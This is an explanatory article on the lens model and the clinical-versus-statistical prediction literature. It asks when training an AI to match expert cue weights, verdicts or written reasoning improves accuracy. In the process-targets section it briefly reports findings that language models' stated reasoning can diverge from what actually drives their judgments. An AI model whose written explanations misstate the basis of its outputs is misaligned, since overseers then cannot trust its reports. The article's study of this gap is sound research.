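# When does matching expert reasoning make an AI more accurate?

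## How an expert's reasoning can be compared with the facts

Doctors, loan officers and weather forecasters all make predictions from several pieces of information, each an imperfect guide to the answer. A developer who builds an AI for such a task can train it to weigh the information as an expert would, or train it to get the right answer by any method. These aims can conflict even though experts tend to be right, because an expert may weigh the evidence badly and an AI may reach correct answers in a way that no expert would recognize. Psychologists have compared experts' reasoning with the facts since the 1950s, often with a tool called the lens model. Researchers can also use it to calculate how much accuracy an AI gains by agreeing with an expert, and when it gains none.

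### Pneumonia before the X-ray

A chest X-ray would show whether a patient with a cough and a fever has pneumonia, but doctors do not X-ray everyone who coughs, so they start from what they can see, hear and measure. Tape, Heckerling and colleagues (1991), in *Use of Clinical Judgment Analysis to Explain Regional Variations in Physicians' Accuracies*, tested how well this works. Emergency doctors in Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia recorded the clinical findings of 1,411 patients for whom they had ordered an X-ray, and estimated the probability that each X-ray would show pneumonia.

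Each finding is a *cue*, a piece of information about a case that a judge can use. In this literature, a "judge" is anyone who makes the judgment. The X-ray result is the *criterion*, the standard the researchers use to score the judgment. *Predicting Pneumonia in Adults with Respiratory Illness* (Ebell, 2007) describes a formula for the same task that uses five cues: a temperature above 37.8°C, a pulse above 100 beats per minute, crackling sounds in the lungs, weakened breath sounds, and the absence of asthma.

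Some of these cues predict the criterion better than others, and how well a cue predicts it is called its *cue validity*. A regression, a statistical procedure that finds the weights with which a set of cues best reproduces some other quantity, gives a rough estimate of cue validity. *Can history and exam alone reliably predict pneumonia?* reprints the regression version of the five-cue formula, in which the absence of asthma has a weight of 0.691, crackles 0.658, and a fast pulse 0.428.

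A *cue weight* is how much a cue moves the doctor's judgment. Researchers measure it by collecting many of the doctor's estimates and running the same kind of regression on them, so they don't need to ask the doctor about it. A doctor who is alarmed by a racing pulse and ignores asthma will have weights that differ from the validities, however the doctor describes the method.

Even a doctor who weighted the cues perfectly would make mistakes when the cues don't contain enough information to settle the diagnosis. *Can history and exam alone reliably predict pneumonia?* describes a test of six published formulas on 129 patients of Dutch family doctors, 26 of whom had pneumonia. Only a formula that added a blood test for inflammation did reliably better than chance, and it scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A task like this, where the cues predict the criterion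 poorly however one combines them, is a noisy environment.

What a set of findings implies also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the predicted event is among all cases. Ebell gives the example of a 56-year-old man with four of the five cues: a fever, a fast pulse, crackles and no asthma. In an ordinary family practice, where the base rate of pneumonia is about 5 percent, his chance of having it is 27 percent. In an emergency department, where the base rate is about 15 percent, his chance is 56 percent. The findings multiply the odds by roughly seven in both places. At a base rate of 1 percent, they would mean a chance of only about 7 percent, which is why even good judges have trouble predicting rare events.

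Tape and colleagues measured the doctors' accuracy as the correlation between their estimates and the outcomes, which is 1 when the two rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. It was 0.41 in Illinois, 0.55 in Virginia and 0.66 in Nebraska. The Illinois doctors scored lowest mostly because their patients were harder to diagnose. Doctors at the three sites weighed cues such as asthma, cough, rapid breathing and age very differently, but the weights that best predicted the X-rays differed between the sites in much the same way. Doctors at every site were therefore using the cues in a way close to the best for their own patients. An AI that copied the Nebraska doctors' weights would have fitted the Illinois patients less well, even though the Nebraska doctors had the best record.

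### The lens model and its equation

Distinguishing a poor judge from a hard task requires describing both in the same terms, and the psychologist Egon Brunswik provided a way to do so. He originally studied perception. People cannot observe an object's size or distance directly, so they infer it from cues, which act like a lens between the person and the object. According to *Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025), the lens idea came from his colleague Fritz Heider, and Brunswik added the experiments and the numbers. The usual diagram has the criterion on the left, the cues in the middle and the judgment on the right. Lines from the cues to the criterion represent cue validities, and lines from the cues to the judgment represent cue weights. An arc joins the judgment directly to the criterion, and its strength is the judge's accuracy.

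Kenneth Hammond applied the scheme to expert judgment in 1955. He had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with the patients' results on a standard IQ test. Kaufmann and colleagues give the median correlation as 0.47. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether the psychologists used the scores badly or the scores contain little information about IQ.

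An equation from 1964 separates the possibilities. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set it out in a standard form. One first fits two regressions on the same cues. The first finds the weighted sum of cues that best reproduces the expert's judgments, and the second finds the weighted sum that best predicts the criterion. Each regression leaves a remainder that its weighted sum does not account for. Five quantities follow:

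- Achievement (ra) is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the criterion.
- Predictability (Re) is the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures the task, and it is low in a noisy environment.
- Consistency (Rs) is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the expert's own weighted sum, so it measures how closely the expert's decisions follow the expert's own linear model.
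- Matching (G) is the correlation between the two weighted sums, the expert's and the best one. It is high when the expert weighs the cues much as the facts would require.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders.

The lens model equation ties them together:

ra = G·Rs·Re + C·√(1−Rs²)·√(1−Re²)

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of judgments to which one can fit the regressions. Regression splits both the judgments and the criterion into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. The expert's weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with the criterion's remainder, and the criterion's weighted sum is uncorrelated with the expert's remainder. So the judgments and the criterion can correlate only through their weighted sums, which gives the term with G, and through their remainders, which gives the term with C.

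C, the least intuitive of the five, measures what the expert's judgments and the criterion share that the two linear models miss. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, explain the lens model with a study in which pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, from biopsy slides, and the researcher compared their judgments with how long the patients lived. If a pathologist notices something on the slide that helps predict survival but isn't on the researcher's list of cues, C will be above zero. C will also be above zero if two features are dangerous only in combination and the pathologist treats them that way, because a weighted sum cannot represent the combination.

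C is usually small. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average of 0.05, and Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann cite an average of 0.08. It was 0.13 in tasks where the judges had to read or find the cues themselves, and 0.03 where the researchers gave them the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth take this difference as a sign that the judges were using information missing from the researchers' models, which makes it relevant evidence on whether experts know more than a formula can capture.

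If Re is 0.8, G is 0.7, Rs is 0.8 and C is 0, the expert's achievement is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.45. These four values are invented, but those for G, Rs and Re are not far from Karelaia and Hogarth's averages of measured values, which are all close to 0.8.

A *model of the judge* is a formula, here a weighted sum of the cues, that is fitted to an expert's judgments and used in the expert's place. It uses the expert's weights, good and bad, but applies them the same way every time, so its consistency is 1 and its accuracy is G·Re, or 0.56. The best weighted sum of the same cues has an accuracy of Re, or 0.80. Of the 0.35 gap in accuracy between the expert and the best formula, about 0.11 comes from inconsistency and 0.24 from weighing the cues wrongly. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, use the loss from inconsistency, G·Re − ra, to measure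 the gain from replacing a judge with a model of the judge.

The model of the judge, a formula made from the expert's own judgments, leaves out whatever the expert knew beyond the weighted sum. In the example, with Rs and Re both at 0.8, C is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The expert would need a C of about 0.31, several times the usual average, to be as accurate as the model.

The equation suits tasks in which someone makes many judgments of the same kind from several fallible cues (Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth, 2021), so it is of little use for a one-off decision. Because it uses correlations, it also does not measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. A doctor who doubled every probability would have the same achievement but would send many more people for X-rays. For this reason, *Seven components of judgmental forecasting skill* (1994) uses a different score that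 counts bias as well as predictability, match and reliability. Bias matters most when a judge moves to a place with a different base rate and keeps the old starting point.

### What agreement with an expert implies about accuracy

Suppose a developer trains an AI to weigh cues as the expert does, and largely succeeds. How accurate will the AI be? Researchers who study conflict between people had already drawn a diagram that includes two judges. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* reproduces a version that shows a single criterion, each judge's achievement, and the agreement between the judges. Here the expert is one judge and the AI is the other.

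Assume that the AI uses the same cues as the expert, adds them up with weights of its own and is perfectly consistent. Its judgments are then identical to its weighted sums. Call the correlation between its weighted sums and the expert's m, for agreement. Put all the weighted sums on a common scale, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and write S for the expert's. The AI's sum A and the best sum B can each be split into a part that follows the expert and a part that does not:

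A = m·S + √(1−m²)·D

B = G·S + √(1−G²)·F

D stands for the AI's departures from the expert, and F for what the best formula contains and the expert's weights miss. Neither correlates with S. If d is the correlation between D and F, multiplying out gives the AI's own matching:

matching of the AI = m·G + d·√(1−m²)·√(1−G²)

The AI's accuracy is this number times Re. The result now depends entirely on d, which describes whether the AI departs from the expert in a useful direction.

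If the AI's departures from the expert are unrelated to the criterion, d is zero and accuracy is simply m·G·Re. More agreement with the expert then always raises accuracy, in proportion to G·Re. With G at 0.7 and Re at 0.8, raising m by 0.1 adds 0.056 to accuracy. If the expert weighs the cues better, with G at 0.95, the same step adds 0.076. In a noisy environment, with Re at 0.3 and G at 0.7, it adds 0.021. Here m takes the place of the expert's own consistency in the formula, so an AI that agrees with the expert at 0.8 is as accurate as the expert in the earlier example, at 0.45.

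But d can be anything from −1 to 1, so the AI's matching can lie anywhere in mG ± √((1−m²)(1−G²)), although with only two cues it must be at one end or the other. The LessWrong post *When is correlation transitive?* proves that these are the tightest possible bounds for any three quantities. *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (Cook, 2019) explains the geometry, in which a correlation is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. If m is 0.8 and G is 0.7, the AI's arrow is about 37 degrees from the expert's, and the best formula's arrow is about 46 degrees from the expert's. The angle between the AI's arrow and the best formula's can then be as small as 9 degrees or as large as 82, depending on whether the AI differs from the expert in the direction of the best formula or directly away from it.

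In terms of accuracy these are very different places to end up. With Re at 0.8, the equation gives the following:

| Agreement with the expert (m) | Accuracy if G = 0.7 | Accuracy if G = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.02 to 0.80 (0.39 if d = 0) | 0.35 to 0.71 (0.53 if d = 0) |
| 0.8 | 0.11 to 0.79 (0.45 if d = 0) | 0.46 to 0.76 (0.61 if d = 0) |
| 0.9 | 0.25 to 0.75 (0.50 if d = 0) | 0.58 to 0.79 (0.68 if d = 0) |
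| 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

With the weaker expert, an AI whose agreement (m) is 0.7 could be useless or as accurate as any weighted sum can be. The most accurate linear AI has an m equal to G, by the definition of G, and G is 0.7 for this expert. Training that AI until it agreed perfectly with the expert would lower its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.56. With the stronger expert, the same training would lower accuracy by only 0.04, and any AI with an m of 0.9 must have an accuracy of at least 0.58.

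This algebra doesn't describe actual experts or AI systems, but it shows which facts one would need. G·Re measures how good a perfect copy of the expert would be, and the sign of d shows whether an imperfect copy errs in a helpful direction. *When is correlation transitive?* offers some support for assuming that d is zero, because the product m·G is the right average when the directions are random, but participants in the comments under the post agree that this estimate is useful only when one knows nothing else about what drives the correlations. A developer usually does know something else. For example, an AI that has also learned from outcomes should depart from the expert in the direction of the facts, while one trained on patients from another region may depart in any direction.

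The limit of 0.80 also assumes that the AI only adds up the expert's cues. An AI can exceed 0.80 if it finds a useful combination of cues or has a blood test result that the expert never saw. It may then agree less with the expert.

### Process, verdict and outcome targets

So far "matching the expert" has meant matching the expert's weights, but a developer can train or test an AI on other things, which are easy to confuse. In the pneumonia task, an *outcome target* is what the X-rays showed, a *verdict target* is the doctors' final estimates, and a *process target* is how the doctors reached those estimates. In other fields, an outcome target can be any checkable answer, such as a proof.

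Verdict targets can mislead, because people readily treat an expert's verdict as the fact itself. If the criterion is the expert's own verdict, the best linear model of the criterion is also the linear model of the expert, so G is 1 by construction. The range in the table then narrows to a single value, and the AI's score becomes m·Rs, which rises only with agreement.

With the earlier numbers, the best formula scores 0.80 against the outcomes and the model of the expert scores 0.56. These scores swap when both are compared with the expert's verdicts instead. A developer who had only the verdicts would therefore choose the model of the expert, which is less accurate, based on what looked like good evidence.

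Studies use an expert's judgment as the criterion often enough that reviewers have to decide how to handle them. In one study that Kaufmann and Wittmann include, thirteen physicians judged the severity of heart failure from patient profiles, and the criterion was another physician's judgment. In another, forty general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, and the criterion was the judgment of an expert on the guidelines. G is not automatically 1 in these studies, since the physicians being tested are not the expert who set the standard. But a high score still means agreement with that expert, and it shows accuracy only as far as the expert is right. Kaufmann and Wittmann class such criteria as subjective and analyze them separately from objective ones. Karelaia and Hogarth excluded a group of studies that used other people's judgments as the criterion. The distinction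 between subjective and objective criteria is not perfectly sharp, since even an X-ray result depends on someone's reading of the image.

Process targets come in two forms. The first is a set of cue weights inferred from decisions, as in the lens model. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, apply this approach to language models. They fit one regression to an organization's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases, then measure whether the two sets of weights point in the same direction. They want to catch a model that reaches the right decision for the wrong reasons, which comparing decisions alone would miss. Their measure is close to m but not identical. For example, feverish patients tend to have a fast pulse, so an AI that relies on temperature and a doctor who relies on pulse would have different weights but give many patients similar scores. The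 two measures coincide when the cues are uncorrelated and on a common scale.

For a simple linear AI, this kind of process target is almost the same as a verdict target, because fitting a weighted sum to enough of the expert's verdicts recovers the expert's weights. The two targets differ when the AI can use other information or combine cues in its own way, as a language model can.

The other form of process target is the expert's written, step-by-step reasoning. The AI either learns to produce similar explanations or has its own marked against the expert's. Written steps can express exceptions and combinations that a list of weights can't, but they are further from the behavior that determines accuracy. Weller and Barkett note earlier findings that a language model's stated reasoning can diverge from what drives its output. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) tests a related gap in 13 language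 models. In each of 500 scenarios, it changes one cue, holds everything else fixed and measures how far the model's judgment moves. Models that recognized the same piece of evidence gave it very different weight in their final judgments. An AI could therefore write, as a good doctor would, that the absence of asthma makes pneumonia more likely, yet give that fact almost no weight in its estimate.

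Cue weights don't show the mental process behind a judgment either. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* objects that the regression version of the lens model focused on achievement and neglected this process. With human experts, researchers can only infer the use of cues from judgments, but with an AI they can also examine its internal states. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and separately trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the models' internal states. The classifiers told the texts apart well, but the models' own answers often ranked them the wrong way round, so the models misused valid information that was present in their internal states. Laubrock then trained a model on an outcome target by adding 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to its training data. Its answers improved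 on newspaper and textbook passages but were inverted on chat messages.

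## Clinicians against formulas: the meta-analyses

A language model can contain valid information and still combine it badly. In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether human experts do the same. His book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, someone thinks about the facts, perhaps discusses them with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, also called actuarial or mechanical, a fixed formula or table produces the prediction. The word "clinical" covers parole boards, admissions committees and loan officers as well as doctors, because all of them combine the evidence in their heads. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with moving this question to the center of applied psychology.

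Meehl's question was about how people combine information, however they gather it. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that a formula can include interview notes and that a psychologist can interpret test scores by intuition. One of their examples is a 1941 study by Wittman on predicting which patients with schizophrenia would improve after electroshock therapy. Wittman's scale added up 30 ratings, many of them psychiatrists' impressions, including whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character in Freud's sense. Wittman chose the weights by judgment, based on earlier studies. By the figures that Grove and Meehl reprint, the scale was right for about 81 percent of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45 percent. The psychiatrists' impressions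 evidently contained much information that their overall prognoses failed to use.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a similar result from the study of pathologists and Hodgkin's disease. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of nine features of each slide modestly predicted survival.

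Meehl found about 20 comparisons of clinicians with formulas. The formula was at least as accurate in all but one, which he credited to the clinicians. A later critic found a statistical error in that comparison, and correcting it made the result a tie. Dawes, Faust and Meehl brought the argument to a wider scientific audience in *Science* in 1989.

These studies also bear on how to train an AI. A formula fitted to outcomes is a very simple AI trained to predict what happens, while an AI trained to match experts' verdicts would learn to copy the clinicians' predictions.

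### The 136 studies

Grove, Zald and colleagues later tried to collect every comparison of this kind. Grove and Meehl described the results in 1996, and the full analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, followed in 2000. To qualify, a study had to predict human behavior or something about health, and report the accuracy of at least one human prediction and at least one mechanical one. The search covered work published in English since the 1920s and produced 136 studies with 617 comparisons. Their subjects included jaundice, parole violations, business failures and football games.

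Both methods had to make predictions about the same people, so that neither could gain from having easier cases. For the same reason, the researchers left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to judge a case. The formula could not have information that the clinician lacked, and in most of the studies the clinician had more. The researchers also excluded studies that reported no significant difference between the methods but gave no figures, so the true share of ties may be somewhat higher than the one they found.

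Some studies reported correlations and others reported hit rates, the share of predictions that turned out right. The researchers converted both to a common scale and subtracted the clinicians' score from the formula's. If a study had several comparisons, they took the median difference. On this scale, a difference of 0.1 corresponds to a hit rate of 60 percent for the formula and 50 percent for the clinicians, or to correlations of 0.57 and 0.50. The researchers counted smaller differences as ties.

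Formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, clinicians in 8, and the other 65 were near ties. (The 1996 account had one more win for the formulas and one fewer tie.) The formulas' average lead was 0.086. If clinicians were right half the time, a formula with that lead would be right about 58.5 percent of the time. That improvement is modest but consistent. If only luck separated the methods, clinicians should have come out ahead in about as many studies as formulas did.

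A formula that beats clinicians can still be inaccurate. Dawes and colleagues note that the best formulas for outcomes such as academic success and parole violation usually reach correlations of only 0.3 or 0.4. Much of what determines these outcomes, such as which old friends a parolee runs into in the first days out of prison, happens after the prediction.

For a developer, the near ties matter as much as the wins. In almost half of the studies, an AI that perfectly copied the clinicians' verdicts would have been about as accurate as the formula. But Grove and Meehl observe that clinicians and formulas usually disagree in a sizable share of cases, so the two would have made different mistakes. On such a task, an AI's disagreement with the expert is poor evidence that the AI is worse.

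### Interviews and other extra information

Grove, Zald and colleagues found that clinicians' results against the formula were not significantly different when they had more data than it used. Training and experience made no significant difference either, though the judges ranged from novices to medical specialists with many years in the field.

Clinicians did worse relative to the formula when they had information from an interview. The formula's lead averaged 0.224 in these studies and 0.070 in the rest. If clinicians were right half the time in both groups of studies, the formula would be right about 72 percent of the time in the studies with interviews and 57 percent in the others.

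Sarbin's 1943 study of college counselors is an early example of how little an interview can add. The counselors read each freshman's test scores, a personality inventory, a report by another interviewer and an eight-page form about matters such as hobbies and books at home. They then interviewed the student and predicted the student's grades. Sarbin's formula used only an aptitude test and the high school record, both of which the counselors also had, and was about as accurate as the counselors for women and more accurate for men.

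Perhaps an interview supplies many vivid cues of low validity, and a judge who gives them weight gives less to better cues. In the lens model, this would lower matching (G). Grove, Zald and colleagues could not test this directly, because they compared studies that differed in many ways rather than randomly assigning clinicians to hold or skip interviews. Interviews may be more common in tasks where clinicians do badly anyway.

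The formula's lead was smaller in studies with medical data (0.083) than in those without (0.16). In seven of the eight studies where clinicians beat the formula, they had more data than it did. The eight studies had no field or type of clinician in common, and Grove and Meehl think the extra data, together with chance, probably explains all eight results.

Dawes and colleagues explain why clinicians' wins are hard to interpret. A clinician who had more information than the formula may have won because of it, and a formula that included the same information might have done as well or better. A loss is easier to interpret, because the clinician must have combined the information badly. In a 1989 study, intensive care specialists predicted patients' outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the specialists had examined the patients in person. A later version, APACHE-III, was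 better than doctors at predicting which patients would survive to leave the hospital.

A second large review, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir and colleagues, 2006), covers only predictions by mental health practitioners. The researchers searched 56 years of research and calculated 92 effect sizes from 67 studies. Formulas were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13 percent more accurate in the most stringent sample, which contributed 48 of the effect sizes. The difference depended on what people were predicting, the setting in which they had gathered the data, the type of formula, and how much information the clinicians and the formulas had. Grove, Zald and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of extra data. Both reviews found formulas more accurate overall, but they cover overlapping literatures, so the later review is only partly independent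 confirmation.

### Hiring and admissions

Employers and universities often ask experienced staff to form an overall impression of each applicant. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared such impressions with formulas in 25 samples from 17 studies. The experts knew the jobs and organizations in question, and many of them had more information than the formula. The average correlations with later results were as follows:

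| What they predicted | Formula | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results, such as finishing a degree | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Some of this lead may be due to overfitting. A regression fitted to a small sample partly fits chance patterns in that sample, so it looks more accurate than it will be on new applicants. In one sample of 35 workers, a regression on tests, interviews, exercises and background information had a correlation of 0.78 with job performance, against 0.35 for the human assessors. The regression would be unlikely to do that well on another 35 workers. When Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for this problem, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five criteria but did not reverse for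 any of the five.

Eight of the 25 samples avoid the problem because their formulas weighted every score equally and so fitted nothing to the sample. The formula still beat the experts in all eight, by 0.07 to 0.17. The experts would therefore have done better by adding up the scores, without judging which cues matter most.

The experts did better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples. In that sample of 38 students, faculty ratings correlated 0.74 with the academic outcome, compared with 0.54 for the formula, but the faculty again had information that the formula did not use.

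Kuncel and colleagues suggest that assessors may respond too strongly to an applicant's personality or manner, which would fit the finding about interviews. But the measure of job performance was a supervisor's rating, and supervisors may respond to personality and manner too.

### Diagnosis

Formulas have a weaker record in physical medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) examined 31 studies of 13 conditions, including blood clots, throat infections, broken ankles and pneumonia. Each study compared doctors' diagnoses with a formula's for the same patients, and used an objective test or later follow-up to establish who had the condition. The review included only formulas that had been tested on different patients from those used to develop them. This rules out the kind of illusion that small samples create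 in hiring studies.

Sanders and colleagues counted missed diagnoses and false alarms separately. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, doctors and formulas missed about the same proportion of diagnoses, and in 9 of these the formula raised fewer false alarms. In 8 comparisons the formula missed more diagnoses, and it raised fewer false alarms in only 2 of those. In the remaining 2 it missed fewer diagnoses but raised more false alarms. So the formulas clearly won 9 comparisons and clearly lost at least 6, a far more even result than in psychology.

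The paper attributes most of the differences to where each side draws the line between "probably sick" and "probably healthy". In one study of 8,138 patients with a suspected blood clot in the lung, doctors treated an estimated risk below 15 percent as low. At that threshold, they caught 71 percent of the clots and correctly cleared 69 percent of the patients without one. The PERC rule, a checklist, caught 96 percent of the clots but cleared only 25 percent of the patients without one. The checklist is much more cautious, but that doesn't make it better at distinguishing patients who have a clot from those who don't.

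A smaller study of 607 patients compares doctors with a formula at a similar level of caution. Doctors caught 54 percent of clots and cleared 76 percent of patients without clots. The Wells score, a points system, caught 59 percent and cleared 78 percent with its higher cutoff, and caught 79 percent and cleared 57 percent with its lower one. Moving the cutoff changed these rates far more than replacing the doctors with the formula did.

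In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors gave their opinions as part of a procedure that also had them collect data in a structured way, often on the same cues the formula used. That could make anyone's judgments more consistent, and it may partly explain why doctors do well in these studies. Other flaws favor the formulas. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts, and in many of them the researchers who worked out the formula's answer may already have known the diagnosis.

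### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which an expert should overrule the formula. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the movies, and it gives a probability of 0.84 that Professor X will go on Friday night. The sociologist learns that Professor X broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, but it would be absurd to stick to 0.84. Each such event is rare, but there are many kinds, so together they might affect a good number of cases.

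Grove and Meehl doubt that this justifies overruling the formula often in practice. The clinician and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall. The studies show that they aren't more accurate, so clinicians must be wrong more often than right when they depart from the formula.

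This argument is sound for all disagreements taken together, but Grove and Meehl recognize that it does not resolve whether clinicians should overrule the formula in broken-leg cases. A clinician may depart from the formula deliberately, because of some special fact, or unintentionally, by weighing the usual facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose a clinician and a formula make yes-or-no predictions and disagree in 200 cases. In 40 of them the clinician has deliberately overruled the formula, and is right 30 times. In the other 160 the clinician is right only 60 times. Overall, the clinician is right 90 times and the formula 110 times. Forbidding the deliberate exceptions would make this clinician less accurate. The best policy would be to follow the formula except in those 40 cases, which would give 130 correct answers.

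These numbers are invented, and in 1996 Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They advised allowing exceptions but setting a high threshold for them. A hip cast is easy to verify, and everyone agrees that it would keep a person from going out that evening. A parole board's feeling that a prisoner has changed is hard to verify, and people don't all agree on what it predicts.

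Some experiments have tested what happens when people see a formula's answer and may change it. In 1968 Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis with the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen repeated the design in 1986 with baseball. They told people, correctly, that among candidates for the Most Valuable Player award, the one whose team finished higher had won 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have run such experiments in only a few settings.

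Dawes also ran a test on his colleagues at the University of Oregon, where a formula screened out the weakest applicants to graduate school. Without telling the admissions committee, he passed along any rejected applicant who seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores did not capture. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every such applicant below the cutoff, there was one above it with a comparable strength. Strengths that seemed rare enough in a single file to justify overriding the formula were fairly common across the pool.

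The choice of process target also affects whether an AI can learn broken-leg exceptions. A regression on an expert's past decisions can't estimate a weight for a fact that appears once in a thousand cases, so an AI that matched the expert's cue weights would not learn to make the exception, but one that learned from the expert's written reasons might.

### Holt's objections and others

The psychologist Robert Holt, who defended clinical judgment for decades, argued in 1958 that Meehl's studies were unfair because they mostly compared tested formulas with "naive" clinicians, who had never checked whether their methods worked on the task. He wanted formulas compared with "sophisticated" clinicians, who would first study what success required, run pilot studies and find out which of their cues were useful.

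Grove and Meehl reply that the evidence on whether feedback helps is mixed. In a 1965 study, Goldberg gave judges immediate feedback over 861 trials with MMPI profiles, and they still were not nearly as accurate as a formula that weighted four scores equally. When feedback does help, it tends to bring weak judges up to the level of good ones without making the good ones more accurate than the formula. Grove and Meehl also see a double standard, because anything clinicians learn from their mistakes can be added to the formula too. However, Goldberg's study used psychiatric diagnosis as the criterion, which is another expert's judgment, so the study is not the best evidence about learning from facts.

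Holt and other critics also held that a clinician's task is to understand a person, which involves more than prediction. Grove and Meehl dismiss this objection, arguing that a clinician who advises a court or a medical school is paid to help with a decision, and that studies can test whether deeper understanding improves decisions. They are right about such decisions, but their argument does not apply to psychotherapy or other work that doesn't require a forecast.

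Grove and Meehl also reject the common objection that statistics describe groups and so don't apply to a unique individual. They imagine a dictator who forces a prisoner to play Russian roulette with one of two revolvers, one with a single bullet in its six chambers and the other with five. The prisoner will play only once, but the choice clearly matters. They do take seriously a version of the objection which says that each person belongs to many groups with different rates, and that there is no perfect rule for choosing among them. For example, an insurer's estimate of Meehl's chance of dying within a year changed with his age, his heart valve and his daily five-mile walk.

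Critics also doubt that a formula from one clinic will work in another. They have some reason to, since the best weights for predicting pneumonia differed between the emergency doctors' sites in Illinois, Nebraska and Virginia. Grove and Meehl answer that formulas usually lose little accuracy when their weights are somewhat off, and that a clinician who trained elsewhere also uses weights learned there.

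Predictions can also change the outcome. In a study of violence on a psychiatric ward, staff may have taken precautions with the patients they thought dangerous, which would make good predictions look wrong. Dawes and colleagues respond that critics need a different explanation of this kind for each study, and usually have no data to support it. That is a fair answer to someone who dismisses the whole literature, but it doesn't help a hospital judge how well its own staff predict.

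Finally, some people say that one can use both methods instead of choosing between them. Grove and Meehl object that a dean can't both admit and reject the same applicant. However, one can average the two predictions before deciding. Blattberg and Hoch recommended this for business forecasts in 1990, with equal weight on the model and the manager, who often had information that the model lacked. This is closer to Meehl's position than it may seem, because a fixed average is itself a mechanical rule that uses the expert's opinion as one more cue.

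### Wrong weights or inconsistency

Grove and Meehl think clinicians are less accurate than formulas because people can't find the best weights for the cues and don't apply their own weights consistently. They point out that nobody at a supermarket checkout estimates the bill by looking at the pile of groceries. Kuncel and colleagues give the same two reasons, but draw them from lens-model research rather than their own data. The studies in these reviews compare accuracy and seldom measure cue weights, so they can't show how much each problem lowers clinicians' accuracy.

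When training an AI on an expert's reasoning, it matters whether the expert's errors come from inconsistency or from poorly weighted cues. On a task with a predictability (Re) of 0.8, two experts could each have an achievement of about 0.45 for different reasons. One weighs the cues perfectly but has a consistency (Rs) of only 0.56, while the other is perfectly consistent but has a matching (G) of 0.56. A study of clinicians against formulas would find the same scores in both cases, 0.45 for the expert and 0.80 for the best formula. But an AI that copied the first expert's cue weights would reach 0.80, as good as an AI trained on outcomes, while one that copied the second expert's weights would stay at 0.45. To tell which kind of expert they have, researchers must fit a formula to the expert's own judgments and test its predictions against the actual outcomes.

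## Replacing experts with models of themselves

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) ran this test on 29 clinical psychologists. Each psychologist rated the MMPI profiles of 861 patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A profile consisted of 11 scores from the questionnaire. The patients came from seven American hospitals and clinics, whose staff had diagnosed each patient as clearly neurotic or clearly psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a model to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses.

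On average, the psychologists' ratings correlated 0.28 with the diagnoses, and their models' ratings correlated 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on, and no psychologist was much more accurate than his or her model. When Goldberg fitted the models to 123 profiles at a time and tested them against the psychologists on the other 738, the models were still more accurate in 79 percent of the comparisons. But the best weighted sum of the same scores correlated 0.46 with the diagnoses, so replacing the psychologists with their models closed only about a sixth of the gap between the psychologists and that sum.

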